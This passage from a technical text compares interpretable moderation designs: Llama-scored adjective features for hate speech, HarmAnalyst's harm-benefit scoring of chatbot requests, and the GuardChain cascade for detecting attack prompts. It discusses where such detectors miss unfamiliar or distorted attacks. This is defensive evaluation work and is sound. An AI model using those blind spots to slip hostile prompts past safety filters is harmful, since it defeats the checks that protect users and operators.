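Another approach is to choose named features first and have a language model supply their values. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives, such as "hostile", "sexist" and "conciliatory", which social scientists selected to describe hate speech and replies to it. For each adjective, the system asks a Llama model whether the adjective describes the message. The feature's value is the probability that the answer starts with "yes", so the same message always gets the same score. "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" might score 0.95 for "exclusionary" and 0.02 for "conciliatory". These scores would give a simple classifier the information missing from the five hand-built features in the first section.

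This design is called a concept bottleneck because the final classifier receives only the concept scores. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tried several classifiers on the same scores. The table gives the macro F1 of these classifiers with Llama 3.1 8B, of a forest trained on ordinary text features, and of XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

| Task | Forest, text features | Forest, adjectives | Logistic regression, adjectives | XLM-RoBERTa-base |
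|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive German tweets | 0.535 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.747 |
| Open or covert trolling | 0.531 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.645 |
| Hate, counter-speech or neutral | 0.323 | 0.487 | 0.577 | 0.524 |
| Seven kinds of counter-speech | 0.259 | 0.486 | 0.602 | 0.729 |
| Counter-speech or not | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.723 | 0.747 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.670 | 0.678 |

Replacing text features with adjective scores raised the forest's average by 16 points. A logistic regression did better and came within a point of the fine-tuned transformer. The researchers' own classifier, a small neural network that also learns how much weight to give each adjective in each message, averaged 0.685, and XLM-RoBERTa-large averaged 0.713. The regression scored 1.5 points lower than the neural network, but it looks like the best choice for someone who wants a readable model because it has one visible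 weight per adjective and class.

When the researchers asked the same Llama model directly whether messages were hateful, it averaged only 0.42, so the simple classifier's scores don't come from Llama's own judgement. The classifier evidently needs the labelled messages to learn what counts as hateful in each data set, and the adjectives give it enough information to do so.

A moderator can check whether "hostile" fits a message far more easily than whether coordinate 412 does. The scores for the adjectives are less dependable. For one hateful comment, the most influential adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the post it replied to, not the comment itself. When a definition of each adjective was added to the prompt, the new scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the original ones. A score for "hostile" therefore depends on the wording of the prompt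 as well as on the message, and nobody can tell why Llama gave it.

Labadie-Tamayo et al. also asked 15 colleagues to judge the five most influential adjectives for eight replies to hate speech. The colleagues rated 42% of the adjectives as relevant, 30% as possibly relevant and 28% as irrelevant. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations look, not whether they help anyone find errors.

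The final neural network, which the researchers describe as lightweight, has only 76,000 weights, but that count excludes Llama, which has to be run on one question per adjective. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 adjectives. With 100 questions of about 30 tokens each, a ten-word message needs roughly 20,000 times as many multiplications as it would with RoBERTa-base. The system saves some computation by storing its results for the fixed opening of the prompt, but the message comes after the adjective, so Llama has to process the message again for every question. Putting the message first would avoid that, but might change the scores.

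In *HarmAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues apply a similar idea to chatbot requests. A language model lists the actions that could follow if the chatbot complied, the people they could affect, and the harms and benefits to each person. It rates each harm and benefit for severity, likelihood and immediacy, and a formula with adjustable weights combines the ratings into one score. The system had an AUC of at least 0.88 in a preliminary test on harmful prompts.

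The choice of weights can change the verdict. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to open a jammed lock, and the language model lists a burglary (severity 3, likelihood 0.05) and a householder getting back in (benefit 2, likelihood 0.6). With equal weights, the harm is 0.15 and the benefit 1.2, so the chatbot answers. A service for children might multiply harms by ten, which raises the harm to 1.5, so its chatbot would refuse. Anyone can see and dispute that weight, but the verdict depends just as much on the likelihood of 0.05, which comes from the language model. Writing out the whole list before applying the formula also takes far more computing than producing a single score with a fine-tuned encoder.

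### A cheap first stage

All of these designs run a language model on every message. A cascade avoids that by letting a cheap classifier settle the clear cases. Majhi and colleagues built one called GuardChain, which has three stages. A list of text patterns first catches known attack phrases and computer commands. LightGBM scores whatever is left, and its score s decides what happens next:

- above 0.65, the system blocks the prompt
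- below 0.35, it allows the prompt
- from 0.35 to 0.65, it passes the prompt to Mamba, which runs on a GPU.

The table gives F1 for the whole system and its parts.

| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Distorted spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.435 | 0.942 |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.573 | 0.942 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
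| Share passed to Mamba | 1.9% | 20.3% | 3.8% |

On familiar prompts, the full system is worse than either LightGBM or Mamba alone. F1 has already fallen to 0.909 after the first two stages, before Mamba is involved. The pattern list settled 1,051 of the 5,924 prompts on its own, so LightGBM could not correct its mistakes. If the system still caught the same attacks as LightGBM alone, an F1 of 0.909 implies about 400 extra false alarms, or nearly two in five of the prompts that the patterns settled. In a separate experiment that seems to have left out the patterns, a cascade of LightGBM and Mamba scored 0.971, the same as LightGBM alone, so the rule for passing prompts on does not explain the drop.

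The patterns save only about 49 cents per million prompts by skipping LightGBM for 18% of them. At the rate above, a million prompts would produce about 69,000 extra false alarms, and reviewing them at 17 cents each would cost about $11,500. A pattern list would be safer if a match sent the prompt to the GPU instead of blocking it.

On unfamiliar prompts, the system improves on LightGBM but still misses 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks, nearly all of them probably because of the confident errors described earlier. LightGBM never passed those attacks on, so a better third stage could not have caught them. (The patterns caught only one attack, which can't explain the small rise from 0.412 to 0.435, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.)

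Mamba had almost certainly trained on these sources, so its 0.981 is not a realistic target, and the cascade would probably gain less from Mamba on attacks that were new to all three stages.

### What a cascade costs

Every message goes through the first stage, and some also go through the second. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of scoring one message at each stage and p is the share passed on, the expected cost per message is

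c₁ + p × c₂.

This is lower than the cost of running the second stage on everything only if p is below 1 − c₁/c₂. With the prices given earlier, the cost per million messages would be:

| First and second stage | 2% passed on | 20% passed on | Second stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, then DeBERTa | $0.34 | $1.73 | $7.68 |
| Random forest, then DeBERTa | $3.92 | $5.31 | $7.68 |
| LightGBM, then Mamba | $2.91 | $4.13 | $6.80 |

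Majhi and colleagues report a cost of $3.58 for their system on unfamiliar prompts, about half the $6.80 for Mamba alone. Their figure omits the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts it passes to Mamba. Running LightGBM on every prompt costs $2.77, and Mamba then handles 20.3% of them, so the total is 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15, which is 39% less than Mamba alone.

These savings depend on paying for a GPU only while it is working. A small service that rents one by the month pays the same whether 2% or 100% of messages reach it. If running DeBERTa in batches of 32 cut its price to 48 cents, as estimated earlier, it would cost less than a forest that scored messages one at a time. The cheap stage may not be fast either. GuardChain averaged 33 ms per familiar prompt, while Mamba alone took 24 ms.

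The formula also applies when the second stage is a human reviewer. At 17 cents per review, passing on 2% of a million messages costs about $3,300, so the price of either classifier has almost no effect on the total.

A cascade limits which decisions a site can explain, as well as how accurate they are. If the first stage is a short scoring sheet, the site can explain most decisions exactly. But the scoring sheet passes borderline messages to the transformer, whose decisions are opaque, and the senders of those messages are the most likely to appeal.

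### Catching the confident errors

The simplest remedy is to pass on more messages. Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised F1 on unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573 and hardly changed it on familiar ones. But wide bands are expensive. Majhi and colleagues tested distorted spelling with a LightGBM apparently trained only on ordinary text. Widening the band to 0.35 on either side raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.65, but it also raised the share of messages passed on from 4% to 34%. At that share the system costs about $5.11 per million, three quarters of the price of running Mamba on everything, and Mamba alone scored 0.927.

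The band also has to suit the first stage's threshold. On toxic comments, where LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, the standard margin covered every score from 0 to 0.30 and sent 99.5% of comments to the GPU. A safer method is to decide what share of messages the second stage can handle, then use validation data to find the band that sends that share. If missed harm is worse than a false alarm, the band should extend further below the threshold than above it.

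Majhi and colleagues also trained a second LightGBM to decide which prompts to pass to the second stage, using the first one's score and simple features such as prompt length. On familiar prompts, this raised F1 from 0.971 to 0.980 while passing on only 1.1% of them. On distorted prompts, F1 was 0.31, below the 0.35 that the first LightGBM reached alone. The second LightGBM had been trained on errors from ordinary text, so it relied on the first one's confident scores even when distortion had made them wrong.

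A detector for unfamiliar text, such as the check for unknown words described earlier, doesn't rely on the first stage's score. The team can set the detector's threshold so that it triggers on, say, 2% of ordinary validation messages, which adds at most 0.02 × c₂ to the expected cost. The detector will still miss attacks written in everyday words.

Random audits cover those too. The system sends a random share a of the messages that the first stage settled to the second stage as well, and a person checks any disagreement. The expected cost becomes

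c₁ + [p + a(1 − p)] × c₂.

If LightGBM passes 2% of messages to Mamba, having Mamba audit a random 1% of the rest adds about 7 cents per million messages, plus the time spent on disagreements between the two. If LightGBM wrongly allows 300 messages of a new kind, the audit has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. Mamba still has to recognise that message as harmful, so a person should also read a small random sample of the messages that both models allowed.

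An audit of 1% leaves 99% of the confident errors in place, but it gives an estimate of how common they are, which the first stage's scores can't do. Once labelled by people, the audited messages are also the examples needed to retrain the first stage.
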